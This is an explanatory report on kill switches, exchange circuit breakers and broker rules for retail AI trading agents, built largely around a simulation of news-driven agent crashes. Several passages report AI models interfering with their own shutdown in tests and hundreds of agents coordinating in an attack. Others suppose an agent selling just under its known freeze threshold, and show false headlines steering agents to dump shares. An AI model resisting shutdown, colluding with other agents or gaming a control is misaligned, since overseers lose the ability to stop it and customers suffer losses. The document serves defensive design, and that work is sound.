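Hedges make the choice harder. Suppose a customer owns $10,000 of bitcoin at one exchange and has an agent hold a $10,000 short position in bitcoin futures at another. While both positions are open, a change in bitcoin's price has almost no effect on their combined value. If a kill switch closes the futures position but leaves the coins, the customer is exposed to bitcoin's price, and a 15% fall costs them $1,500.

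Freezing both sides keeps the hedge in place at first, but somebody still has to manage it. If bitcoin rises 30%, the coins gain $3,000 at one exchange while the futures lose $3,000 at the other. The futures exchange doesn't count the gain on the coins, so it will demand more collateral. If nobody provides it, the exchange will liquidate the futures and leave the coins unhedged.

A kill switch can also stop an agent halfway through a hedge. The agent might have bought $10,000 of one chip maker's shares and be about to short $10,000 of another's. If the whole industry then falls 10%, the customer loses $1,000 that the short position would have roughly offset.

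| What the stopped agent leaves behind | Reasonable default |
|---|---|
| Shares or coins bought with cash | Freeze, and let the customer decide |
| A complete hedge | Freeze both sides and watch the collateral |
| Half of a hedge | Complete it or undo it promptly |
| Positions that can lose more than the deposit | Close them, with any protective positions last |

Software can apply these defaults only if it has a record of which positions belong together. The agent should therefore label each hedge when it proposes the orders, and the order gate should store the label so that nobody has to ask the agent after the stop.

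### A switch the agent can only turn off

The agent itself should be able to trigger a stop. It may detect the first sign of trouble, such as a quote that hasn't changed for ten minutes or a position that doesn't match its records. If it stops unnecessarily, the customer usually misses only a few trades.

The agent should not be able to block a stop, reset it or resume trading. An error in the agent's own reasoning may have caused the stop, and an agent that has misread its positions may misread them again when it checks whether it can safely continue. After a prompt injection, the attacker's text may still be in the agent's input and could make it resume trading.

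A kill switch can be a single value stored in the order gate, either "running" or "stopped". The agent's credential can change it to "stopped", but only the customer's login, on another device, can change it back. The gate should also start up as "stopped" after a crash. Otherwise, an agent could clear the stop by crashing the gate, even by accident.

If an agent can stop itself, attackers could plant a false report that makes a hedging agent stop just before a large price move. If stopping also sold all the agent's holdings, attackers could force it to sell a thinly traded stock and buy the stock cheaply themselves. The agent should therefore only be able to trigger a freeze, and the customer or a fixed rule should determine whether to sell.

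Some AI models interfered with their own shutdown in tests by the research firm Palisade, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* (May 2025). More than a year later, researchers still didn't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These reports don't show that a retail trading agent would resist being switched off, but a stop at the broker takes little effort and works whether or not the agent cooperates.

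A stop should also work when the monitor fails. If Control Room goes down, the inference engine refuses all requests until Control Room is back. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI introduced this first for research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest within days. An order gate can do the same by refusing new purchases whenever it has received no signal from the monitor for, say, ten seconds. A research job stopped this way only loses time, but a trading account still holds its positions, so the customer needs a way to close them that doesn't depend on the monitor.

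### Drills and a fallback

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but its examples of incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies recommend that these organisations hold drills and build ways to quickly block or end an agent's activity. They also recommend a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

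The guide has two gaps that matter for trading. Its definition of an incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, because it counts the attacker's text as an instruction. The guide also calls for monitoring the model, the harness, the computer and the network, but not the API tokens through which an agent acts. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga raised both points in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but he is right about tokens, as B2Trader's example illustrates. A customer who sees strange orders can't tell at first whether an attacker caused them, so the stop procedure should be the same either way.

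Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. A retail customer could run one in about ten minutes:

1. Have the agent buy $1 of a large coin every ten seconds, and leave one further purchase order waiting far below the market price.
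2. Press the stop button, using only a phone, and note the time.
3. Count the purchases that still go through. Three of them mean a delay of roughly 30 seconds.
4. Check that the waiting order is gone.
5. Try to place an order with the agent's old key or token, which should fail.
6. Sell the coins by hand.

Customers who run several agents should test stopping all of them at once. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Trading agents can also fail together without communicating. If two use the same model and read the same news, a planted post that fools one may well fool the other. The agencies therefore recommend pausing similar agents when one causes an incident.

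The last step of the drill tests the fallback, which is what the customer will do while the agent is off. For an agent that buys an index fund every week, the fallback can be to do nothing. For one that keeps a hedge in place, the customer needs a simple program without a language model, or enough knowledge to do the job by hand. A page with the broker's phone number and a list of the positions that belong together is a good start. At Bybit, customers can't log in to an agent's sub-account through the website or app, so they may need a second program with its own key to sell what the agent bought.

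### Before the agent trades again

Restarting too early can repeat the failure, as Knight's staff found when their attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers. The three agencies recommend rebuilding the agent from known-good versions and checking that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. They also recommend replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. Senior leaders should allow a restart only if they are satisfied with the remaining risk.

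Replaying is easier for trading than for most agent tasks because the customer doesn't need to rerun the language model, which might write something different the second time. They can feed the recorded orders and market prices into the revised order gate and see which order it rejects first. If the agent bought $45,000 of a coin and the revised gate would still let through $20,000, the limits are too loose.

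Before restarting the agent, the customer should also compare the account with the broker's records, because the agent's notes may describe positions it no longer holds. The agent needs a new key and should go back to a stage with lower limits. It should start without the text that misled it, which may still be in its memory.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar steps for a model for long tasks that the company had paused during internal use. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control before it restored limited access. The Insider reported that after the September incident, OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet.

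A repair can be too narrow. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate prices in a live market. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. If a trading agent has bought the wrong coin, only removing that coin from the permitted list would also be too narrow. The customer should also find out why the agent could buy so much of it.

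People hesitate to press a kill switch when strict restart conditions will keep the agent out of service for a week. A customer can avoid this problem by using two kinds of stop. A pause freezes new purchases, and the customer can lift it from a phone after a quick look at the account. A full stop, with the strict restart conditions, follows only if the customer finds an order they cannot explain.

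## Automatic halts when many agents trade at once

A kill switch lets a customer stop one agent, but it is much less useful when thousands of agents read the same false headline within a few minutes. Each agent's sale may be small, but together the sales lower the price, which can make other agents sell too. The price may fall and recover before most customers notice, so a halt has to be automatic to be fast enough. It can be placed at the exchange, where it pauses trading for everybody, or in each agent's order gate.

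### How exchange circuit breakers work

US stock exchanges have one circuit breaker for the whole market and another for single stocks. The market-wide one compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with the previous day's closing level. The SEC's website for investors lists the current thresholds in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
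|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute pause | No pause |
| 13% | 15-minute pause | No pause |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If trading pauses after the index falls 7%, and the index recovers and then drops to that level again, trading continues, according to *What is Circuit Breakers?*, an explainer from the retail broker Moomoo. Market-wide halts are rare. Moomoo counts one day with a halt before 2020, in October 1997, and four in March 2020.

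Until February 2013, the thresholds were drops of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, according to the SEC. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, prices fell about 9%, too little to trigger a halt, and recovered within the hour.

In April 2011, the exchanges proposed a faster mechanism for single stocks, *Limit Up-Limit Down* (LULD). It forbids trades outside a price band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The band is 5% on either side for most large companies' shares and usually 10% for smaller companies' shares. It is wider for very low-priced shares, and for many stocks it doubles during the last 25 minutes of the day.

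The committee that runs the LULD mechanism concluded in the *LULD 2025 Annual Report* that the year's data gave no reason to adjust the bands. The committee was assessing its own system, and the data come from before Robinhood and others opened their platforms to agents.

LULD has so far applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Some exchanges expected to start overnight trading on December 6, 2026, according to a letter from the LULD Plan. The SEC has approved price bands for those hours, which will be phased in. Agents are likely to be active overnight because they can trade while their customers sleep, but fewer people will be awake to buy when a price falls for no good reason.

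### What an exchange can and cannot see

An exchange is a sensible place for a general pause because it can stop every order in a stock, whoever sent it. The rule depends only on prices, so nobody has to decide quickly whether the news is true or whose program is at fault. The exchanges have to pause together, or sellers would move to one that was still open.

IFLR's *PRIMER* quotes Stacey Cunningham, who wrote as president of the New York Stock Exchange that a pause gives investors time to absorb information and understand what is happening. This helps people who are willing to reconsider, but an agent that decided to sell because of a false headline may read the same headline after the pause and make the same decision.

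The exchange has no information on whether a headline is false, whether a thousand of the orders came from one model, or how much any customer has lost. A sharp fall in a single stock also does not trigger the market-wide breaker. If a company makes up 1% of the S&P 500 and its shares lose half their value, the index falls by only 0.5%.

LULD can miss a large, gradual fall because the five-minute average falls too. A stock that drops steadily by 1% a minute is about 26% down after half an hour, but never much more than 2.5% below its five-minute average. Crypto has no common equivalent of either mechanism, and each exchange sets its own rules.

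### Three models read the news

Wang and Saxena, who also studied options agents, examined what happens when many agents trade the same stock (*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026). They measured how three language models react to news and price changes, then placed hundreds of simulated agents that decide in the same way in an artificial market.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market situations, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold. In every situation it held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon, and had either just bought them or paid 3% more than the current price. The price had moved by between −6% and +6% in the last five minutes. In half the situations, the model also saw an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

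Wang and Saxena also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers tweeted from the Associated Press's account that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The other two were a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account.

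| News | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet (2013) | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion (2023) | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the invented investigation, they nearly always sold their entire position. Luna was more careful with the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report and usually replied that the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the press release, so its caution would not protect a customer from a well-made forgery.

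The figures for the Associated Press tweet come from a version that replaced Obama's name with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases. It had apparently memorised the incident, since most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Testing a model on famous hoaxes can therefore make it look more sceptical than it would be of a new hoax written by an attacker.

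The wording of the news made little difference. DeepSeek and Luna also sold in most cases when the headline reported a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation. They still did so when the prompt included summaries from several analysts and a risk manager urging caution. Selling can be reasonable when such news is real, but both models sold without confirmation that it was.

Price changes alone affected the three models differently. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek sold after large falls if its position was already losing money, doing so 89% of the time when the price fell 6%. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if they were losing money. A model like Luna can start a crash by selling on false news but won't make an existing one worse, whereas DeepSeek can both start a crash and worsen one.

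### A market with up to 800 agents

The simulated market trades one asset for an hour. Its true value is always $100, so any fall below that is a mistake by the market. Every second, the price changes by

λ × (shares in buy orders − shares in sell orders) + noise.

In calm conditions λ is $0.0004 per share, so an order to sell 1,000 shares lowers the price by 40 cents. When prices swing, λ can rise fivefold because other traders become less willing to take the opposite side.

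*Value traders* push the price back towards $100 by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it is too low. If somebody sells S shares a second for long enough, the price settles about S/80 dollars below $100, where the value traders buy all S shares each second.

Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and makes a trading decision every 240 seconds, slightly less than the time Wang and Saxena measured for a decision by TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading framework. The agents' decisions are spread over each 240-second interval, and each agent trades with the probabilities measured for its model.

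The simulation applies one of three shocks after ten minutes:

- The invented SEC investigation reaches 14 out of 15 agents. Without agents, it lowers the price by only 0.1%.
- A large investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. This is 200 shares a second, which should lower the price by about $2.50, and the simulated fall was 2.6%.
- An outside crash like the one in 2010 comes from the sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without agents, the price falls 9.2% and recovers within minutes.

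Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After the fake headline, flash crashes occurred in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed for each of the three models.

With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average after the headline. The agents try to sell about 112,000 shares within four minutes, or 467 a second. By the formula above, selling steadily at that rate would lower the price by about 5.8%. The rest of the fall probably happens because the agents sell in blocks of 300, and several blocks can arrive together just as λ is rising. When Wang and Saxena had agents split each sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did every time.

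The investors whose agents sold lost the most. With 400 agents, they ended up 5.2% poorer on average than if they had done nothing. An attacker could profit without hacking any agents by selling the stock short before posting the headline. Each sale would also pass the order gate described earlier, because it closes a position the customer holds.

Agents made the other two shocks worse even though nobody had lied to them. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the large investor's sale lowered the price by 6.7% instead of 2.6%, and the outside crash reached 17.3% instead of 9.2%. Gemini agents did less damage because they bought some of the shares being sold, though the outside crash still reached 10.8%. Luna agents had no effect on either shock because they don't react to prices alone.

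### Freezing orders and limiting losses

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that work outside the model. They are uncommon in published designs of trading agents.

The first is a freeze that stops the agents from sending new orders for ten minutes. It starts when the price falls within one minute by more than three times the standard deviation of its one-minute moves in calm trading. Given the noise in the simulation, a fall of roughly 0.2% is enough. The rule is simple arithmetic on prices and does not wait for a model call.

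The second control is a hard loss limit. An agent whose loss exceeds 3% of a full position stops trading and keeps its shares. A cap also prevents an agent from holding more than 300 shares. The third control lets an agent act on a headline only after a second source has confirmed it.

This table shows the average deepest fall below the true value with 400 DeepSeek agents. The last row uses a simulated version of LULD with a 5% band.

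| Control | Fake headline | Large investor's sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze is the best single control because it works against all three shocks. After the headline, it allows the first few sales and blocks the rest. The loss limit reacts later because agents can sell in response to the headline before any of them has lost 3%, and 6% of the headline runs with this limit still crashed.

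Checking a second source removes the false headline's effect completely, but does not help when agents react to the price. It is also the hardest control to build. A second news site may have copied the first, and all four historical hoaxes came through channels that looked legitimate. When the check failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Adding the freeze and the loss limit prevented all of those crashes.

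### Halting an agent or selling its shares

Many customers would expect a loss limit to sell the shares, as a stop-loss order does. When Wang and Saxena tested a limit that sells at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

The first sales lower the price and take other agents past 3%. Their shares then go on sale too and lower it further. The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, and if all of these reach the market before the value traders can respond, the price falls by

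120,000 × $0.0004 = $48,

even if λ stays at its calm level. The freeze could not prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. When the agents had both controls, the price still collapsed in all 150 runs of the outside crash.

If the agents halt and keep their shares, the value traders have time to buy the shares already for sale, and the price returns to $100. The customers lose nothing permanently, because the asset was worth $100 throughout.

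In a gradual decline, a stop that sells can still be the better choice for a customer acting alone. It becomes dangerous when many others have set a similar trigger, and no customer can see how many have. A broker can see how many of its own customers have, so it shouldn't give every agent the same selling stop by default.

Only customers who own their shares outright can really choose to halt. If an agent has borrowed money, the broker or exchange will liquidate the position when the collateral runs low, which has the same effect on the market as a stop-loss. None of the simulated agents borrowed, so the experiment probably overstates how well halting would work for agents that trade with margin or futures.

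### Why faster models deepen the crash

A faster model could help one customer's agent get out before the worst of a crash, but in the simulation all the agents became faster and the crash got worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 120 seconds instead of every 240, the outside crash deepened from 17.3% to 24.6%. At 60 seconds, it reached 35.9%.

The agents had no more shares to sell than before, but they sold them in less time, so the value traders could buy fewer of them along the way. Each agent also saw the lower price while the original selling was still going on, and DeepSeek tends to sell when it sees its position losing money. With the freeze and the loss limit in place, the crash stayed close to 9.2% even with 60-second decisions. Speed helps in the simple rule that stops the agent, which can run in the order gate without a language model.

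### Why the exchange pause rarely started

The simulated version of LULD did not pause trading in any of the 300 headline runs, which used 200 or 400 agents of each model. It also was never triggered in 1,500 runs with the real hoaxes.

Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average for the last five minutes then includes one minute at $100 and four minutes that average $96, so it is

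(100 + 4 × 96) / 5 = $96.80.

The lower edge of a 5% band around this average is $91.96, so the price is still just inside the band after falling 8%. The same fall within 30 seconds would easily hit the edge.

LULD did better in the outside crash, where it paused trading about twice per run and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. During a pause, the large sell program stopped, but the agents' orders waited in a queue and reached the market afterwards. The simulated market resembles a thinly traded stock, for which real exchanges usually set the band at 10%, so LULD would probably do worse on a real exchange.

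LULD reasonably leaves room for prices to move quickly when real news arrives, since a 5% band around a stale price would stop trading after many ordinary announcements. A freeze on agents can be far more sensitive because it leaves the rest of the market open.

### False halts and lost trading

The freeze also stops trading in normal hours, because the agents' own trades can trigger it. One agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by about 12 cents, so two sales close together can be enough to set it off. In an hour without any shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. It stopped Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so trading stops for up to 24 minutes of a normal hour.

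With both controls, the Gemini agents' trading fell from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings per hour. Some of this drop came from the position cap, which stopped them from holding more shares than they started with. With a cap of 600 shares, they traded as much as they had without controls, and the loss limit protected the market about as well as before.

Raising the freeze's threshold from three standard deviations to five cut false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. The freeze and loss limit together still kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents. Even the more sensitive setting would hardly matter to a customer whose agent trades a few times a week, but it would matter more to one whose agent has to keep a hedge balanced.

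### From the simulation to a real market

The agents in the main experiment all take 240 seconds to decide, but real agents do not all run on the same cycle. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. Varying the cycles therefore raises the number of agents needed for a crash but doesn't remove the danger.

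Varied instructions had a similar effect. When the agents took on five different roles, such as buy-and-hold saver and day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 4% of headline runs, but 400 still crashed it every time. Some variety made things worse. Luna agents had never reacted to price changes alone, but those told to follow market momentum did. When the population included them, the large investor's sale led to a crash in every run.

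The number of agents needed also depends on how easily the market absorbs a sale. Wang and Saxena estimate that 1,500 agents would be enough in a market five times deeper. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent accounts Robinhood reported by September.

This comparison overstates how easily agents could cause a crash. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, while Robinhood's agent accounts held a little over $250 million in October, or roughly $1,700 each. Even the 400 agents in the original thin market hold $12 million, nearly 5% of the total in Robinhood's agent accounts. To match that, about 7,000 average customers would need to have their entire account balances in the same small stock and use agents that react to news in the same way. That could happen in a stock that is popular on social media, but today's retail agents are very unlikely to crash a large company's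 shares. The risk will grow if customers put more money into these accounts or if professional firms use similar models.

The agents' decisions came from a table of measured probabilities, some based on only nine answers. Resampling the answers changed the outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents only slightly, to between 15.8% and 18.1%. But for the large investor's sale with 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 0% to 100%, so that result is weak evidence. The headline result is firmer, because in a check where Luna made a fresh decision for every agent during the ten minutes after the headline, 200 agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs, as they had with the table.

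A more basic limit is that the value traders always know the asset is worth $100 and never run out of money. Real buyers in a crash don't know what a stock is worth, and some of them will be using AI agents too. A freeze on AI agents would therefore stop some buyers as well as sellers, and the price might recover more slowly or fall further.

### The Bank of England's question

Central banks have begun to study whether agents might need their own market-wide control. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed this at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on June 30. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) says that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond similarly to the same triggers, they could amplify price swings when markets are already under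 stress.

She listed questions about possible remedies that simulations could explore. One was whether markets need some equivalent of a circuit breaker or kill switch for AI, which could restrict or halt trading everywhere if malfunctioning models set off a crash, though she did not propose adopting one. Others were whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough and whether the agents' own goals could take public policy into account.

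The Bank had already told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April that it was testing for herding that could amplify selloffs, Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and the Bank disputed this.

Some of the work is part of a joint project with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models manage investment portfolios alongside conventional rule-based managers. The researchers want to find out what makes the models' decisions similar. They also plan to study whether the models amplify stress and how to influence their behaviour, according to a BIS summary.

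Project Logos is about how managers divide money between investments over time, so it may have little bearing on crashes that last a few minutes. It can still help with the earlier question of how alike different models are. In Wang and Saxena's test, the models were very alike when given text about an accounting scandal and quite different when given only a falling price.

A market-wide halt for agents alone would also be hard to apply, because an exchange cannot tell from an order whether an agent placed it. Brokers can identify at least the orders that arrive through a connection built for agents, so they could freeze those orders without stopping anyone else.

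### The case against more halts

An old objection to trading pauses is that people rush to sell before one begins. Economists call this the *magnet effect* because prices seem to be drawn towards the threshold that triggers a pause. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance researcher, used a theoretical model in 1994 to show that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

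Two past cases offer some support. On October 27, 1997, US exchanges paused trading for half an hour after the Dow had fallen 350 points. After they reopened, the index fell another 200 points in less than half an hour and reached the next threshold, which ended trading for the day. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, the market paused, reopened and reached the 7% threshold within minutes. The authorities then suspended the system.

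These cases don't prove that the breakers caused the selling, because investors already had reasons to sell. By contrast, a working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the four US pauses in March 2020 seemed to have calmed trading without causing harm. The exchanges had an interest in that conclusion, but US investors had much less reason to panic after the first pause, because the first two US thresholds are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China.

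A freeze on one agent should create less of a rush because other traders don't know its threshold, but the agent itself may be able to see it. Coinbase, for example, lets agents read their own limits. An agent that would be frozen after a 3% loss might therefore sell at 2.9%. Wang and Saxena's experiment could not show this because their models had no information that a halt was possible. It would be safer not to tell the agent the threshold, although it needs to be told afterwards why its order failed.

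Another objection is that a halt traps people who want to sell. Wang and Saxena tested this by making the asset's true value fall by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and the agents' investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value, so in this test the halts protected investors from selling at the bottom.

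That is good evidence about a single piece of bad news that the market absorbs quickly. But when a company is slowly going bankrupt, every day of waiting costs the customer more. Some customers also need cash by a certain date and care less about the price than about being able to sell at all.

Pauses can also keep buyers out. On August 24, 2015, LULD paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of other investments. When a fund's shares trade below the value of its holdings, traders normally buy them and sell the underlying shares at the same time. With so many pauses that morning, traders often couldn't do both, and some funds' prices fell far below that value.

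An attacker could also trigger a freeze on purpose. In the simulated market, selling about 500 shares lowers the price by 20 cents, roughly the amount that stops every agent for ten minutes. An attacker who knew that many agents were keeping hedges in that stock could freeze them and then move the price against them. Requiring a larger fall to trigger the freeze, or requiring the same fall on a second exchange, would make this more expensive.

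The most useful response to these objections is to halt the agent for the ten minutes but still let the customer sell by hand from a phone. On normal days, the order gate lets closing orders through even after a limit has run out. In a sudden fall, this exemption would let through the kind of sales that deepened the simulated crash, so during the halt it should lapse for shares the customer owns outright. It should remain for borrowed or short positions that could lose more than the deposit.

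## Who is required to hold the controls

A retail customer can set up nearly every control described so far, or none of them. US law has no set of rules specifically for trading agents. The main legal duty falls on brokers, under a rule the SEC wrote in 2010 for much faster programs.

### The market access rule

Before the rule, some brokers let hedge funds and other customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. In the riskiest version, called *unfiltered* or *naked* access, no software checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The broker was legally responsible for every order but might not know about it. SEC (2010) gave the example of a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices a malfunction for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

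Rule 15c3-5 ended unfiltered access. Since July 2011, any broker with direct access to an exchange or a similar electronic venue has had to check orders before sending them. Its controls must be designed to reject:

- orders that exceed a credit limit for the customer, or a capital limit for the broker's own trading;
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates;
- orders that break a rule which applies before entry, such as a trading halt;
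- orders for securities that the broker or customer may not trade.

The broker also has to keep unauthorised people out of its trading systems and send its surveillance staff a report immediately after each trade. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Orders count toward the credit limit as soon as they are sent. The SEC rejected a commenter's proposal to count only completed trades, because a fast program can build up exposure before the first results come back. A broker may count an order at less than its full value if a reasonable model shows that the order is unlikely to fill. It can also divide a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but then it can't use unused credit at one exchange to raise the limit at another.

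These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), only the broker may adjust them during the trading day. The broker can use software from an exchange or another supplier that is independent of the customer, but it must set the limits itself. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of inspection findings, includes firms that failed to do this and let a trading venue set their financial limits without the broker's input.

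There are two main exceptions. The first lets a broker delegate specific legal checks, by written contract, to a customer that is a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The broker cannot delegate the financial limits, and it remains responsible for any checks it delegates. The second covers brokers that forward orders between exchanges to meet the SEC's rules on getting the best displayed price. Those orders have just passed another broker's checks, so the forwarding broker only has to block erroneous ones. Neither exception would let a broker delegate its checks to an AI company that is not a registered broker.

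The first enforcement case under the rule was the one against Knight Capital.

### When the order comes from a customer's agent

The SEC's staff say the controls cover all orders, whether a person types them or a computer generates them. A broker with market access therefore has to check an agent's orders like any others. It is less clear how much this helps the agent's owner, since the rule is meant to limit the broker's losses.

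Suppose a customer deposits $10,000 and the agent spends it all on one stock, which then falls 60%. The customer loses $6,000 and the broker loses nothing. If the agent also borrows $10,000 from the broker to buy more of the stock, the same fall wipes out the deposit and leaves the broker to recover $2,000 from the customer. The rule gives the broker a strong reason to limit borrowing, but almost none to stop an agent from losing the customer's own cash.

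The SEC also expected the checks to protect customers, and the check for erroneous orders does. The SEC's example is an order for 2,000 shares at $2 that someone enters by mistake as 2 shares at $2,000. The same check would not stop an agent from putting the whole account into a failing company at the market price, because that order would not look like a mistake.

Some agents' orders reach the market through two brokers, which weakens the protection further. The rule does not apply to a broker that sends its orders only through another broker. The second broker must set a credit limit, but the SEC's staff consider its "customer" for this purpose to be the first broker, not the account owner. If that limit is $200 million, an agent's $10,000 order uses 0.005% of it. The second broker may ask the first for assurances that it limits its own customers, but the staff do not say that it must.

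The rule also covers only securities. It excludes futures and coins that are not securities, such as bitcoin, and Coinbase's agents can trade both. A customer's protection therefore depends on which product the agent chooses.

Brokers may add to the controls the rule requires, which the SEC described as a baseline. The SEC expected a broker for retail customers to need different controls from one that serves high-frequency traders. A broker could reasonably set lower limits for agents' accounts than for accounts that people trade by hand, but the rule does not require it to treat them differently.

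### Europe and India

The EU's counterpart is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. It requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to set price ranges and maximum order values, order volumes and message counts. Firms must also have a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated staff member turns it back on.

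RTS 6 goes further than the US rule by requiring a kill switch, which it calls "kill functionality". A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a venue must apply pre-trade controls to their orders, and only the firm may change the settings.

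However, these duties may not cover a retail customer's agent. The customer is not an investment firm, and sending orders through a broker's app or API for the broker to forward generally does not count as direct electronic access. EU law's definition of algorithmic trading also excludes systems that only route orders. A broker that only forwards an agent's orders may therefore owe its customers little under RTS 6, although its other duties to them still apply.

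India's securities regulator, SEBI, set rules specifically for retail customers in a circular issued on February 4, 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. It bans open APIs, meaning connections through which a broker cannot trace who is trading. Each customer needs a unique key, and the broker accepts orders only from a fixed network address that it has approved. The exchange must approve each algorithm that brokers offer and give it an identifier, which goes on every order the algorithm places. If an algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can stop all orders with its identifier without stopping other trading.

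The circular also makes the broker solely responsible for handling customers' complaints about algorithmic trading. When an outside company supplies the algorithm, the broker is the principal and the company is its agent in the legal sense. SEBI planned to apply the framework from August 2025, postponed it to October, and then phased it in, with all brokers covered from April 1, 2026.

Language models fit this system poorly. Registration is designed for algorithms with a fixed logic that can be described, and a change to the logic requires a new approval, but an agent's behaviour can change with a new sentence in its prompt. Customers who write their own algorithms have to register them only above ten orders a second, the threshold the exchanges set. No language model trades that fast, so a home-made agent can usually avoid registration. The exchange then has no identifier specific to the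 agent that it can block, and only the broker can stop the agent, by cutting off its API key.

The fixed address and the approvals also make it harder to try out a new agent, but a customer in India who loses money through a registered algorithm at least knows which company must handle the complaint.

### Terms that leave the loss with the customer

American platforms mostly use their contracts to determine who bears losses. Finder compared the published terms of five platforms and found that all of them leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Public makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether a strategy is suitable and for verifying the instructions before switching an agent on. Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated decisions. SoFi's customers bear the risk of any departure from the logic of an AI-generated strategy.

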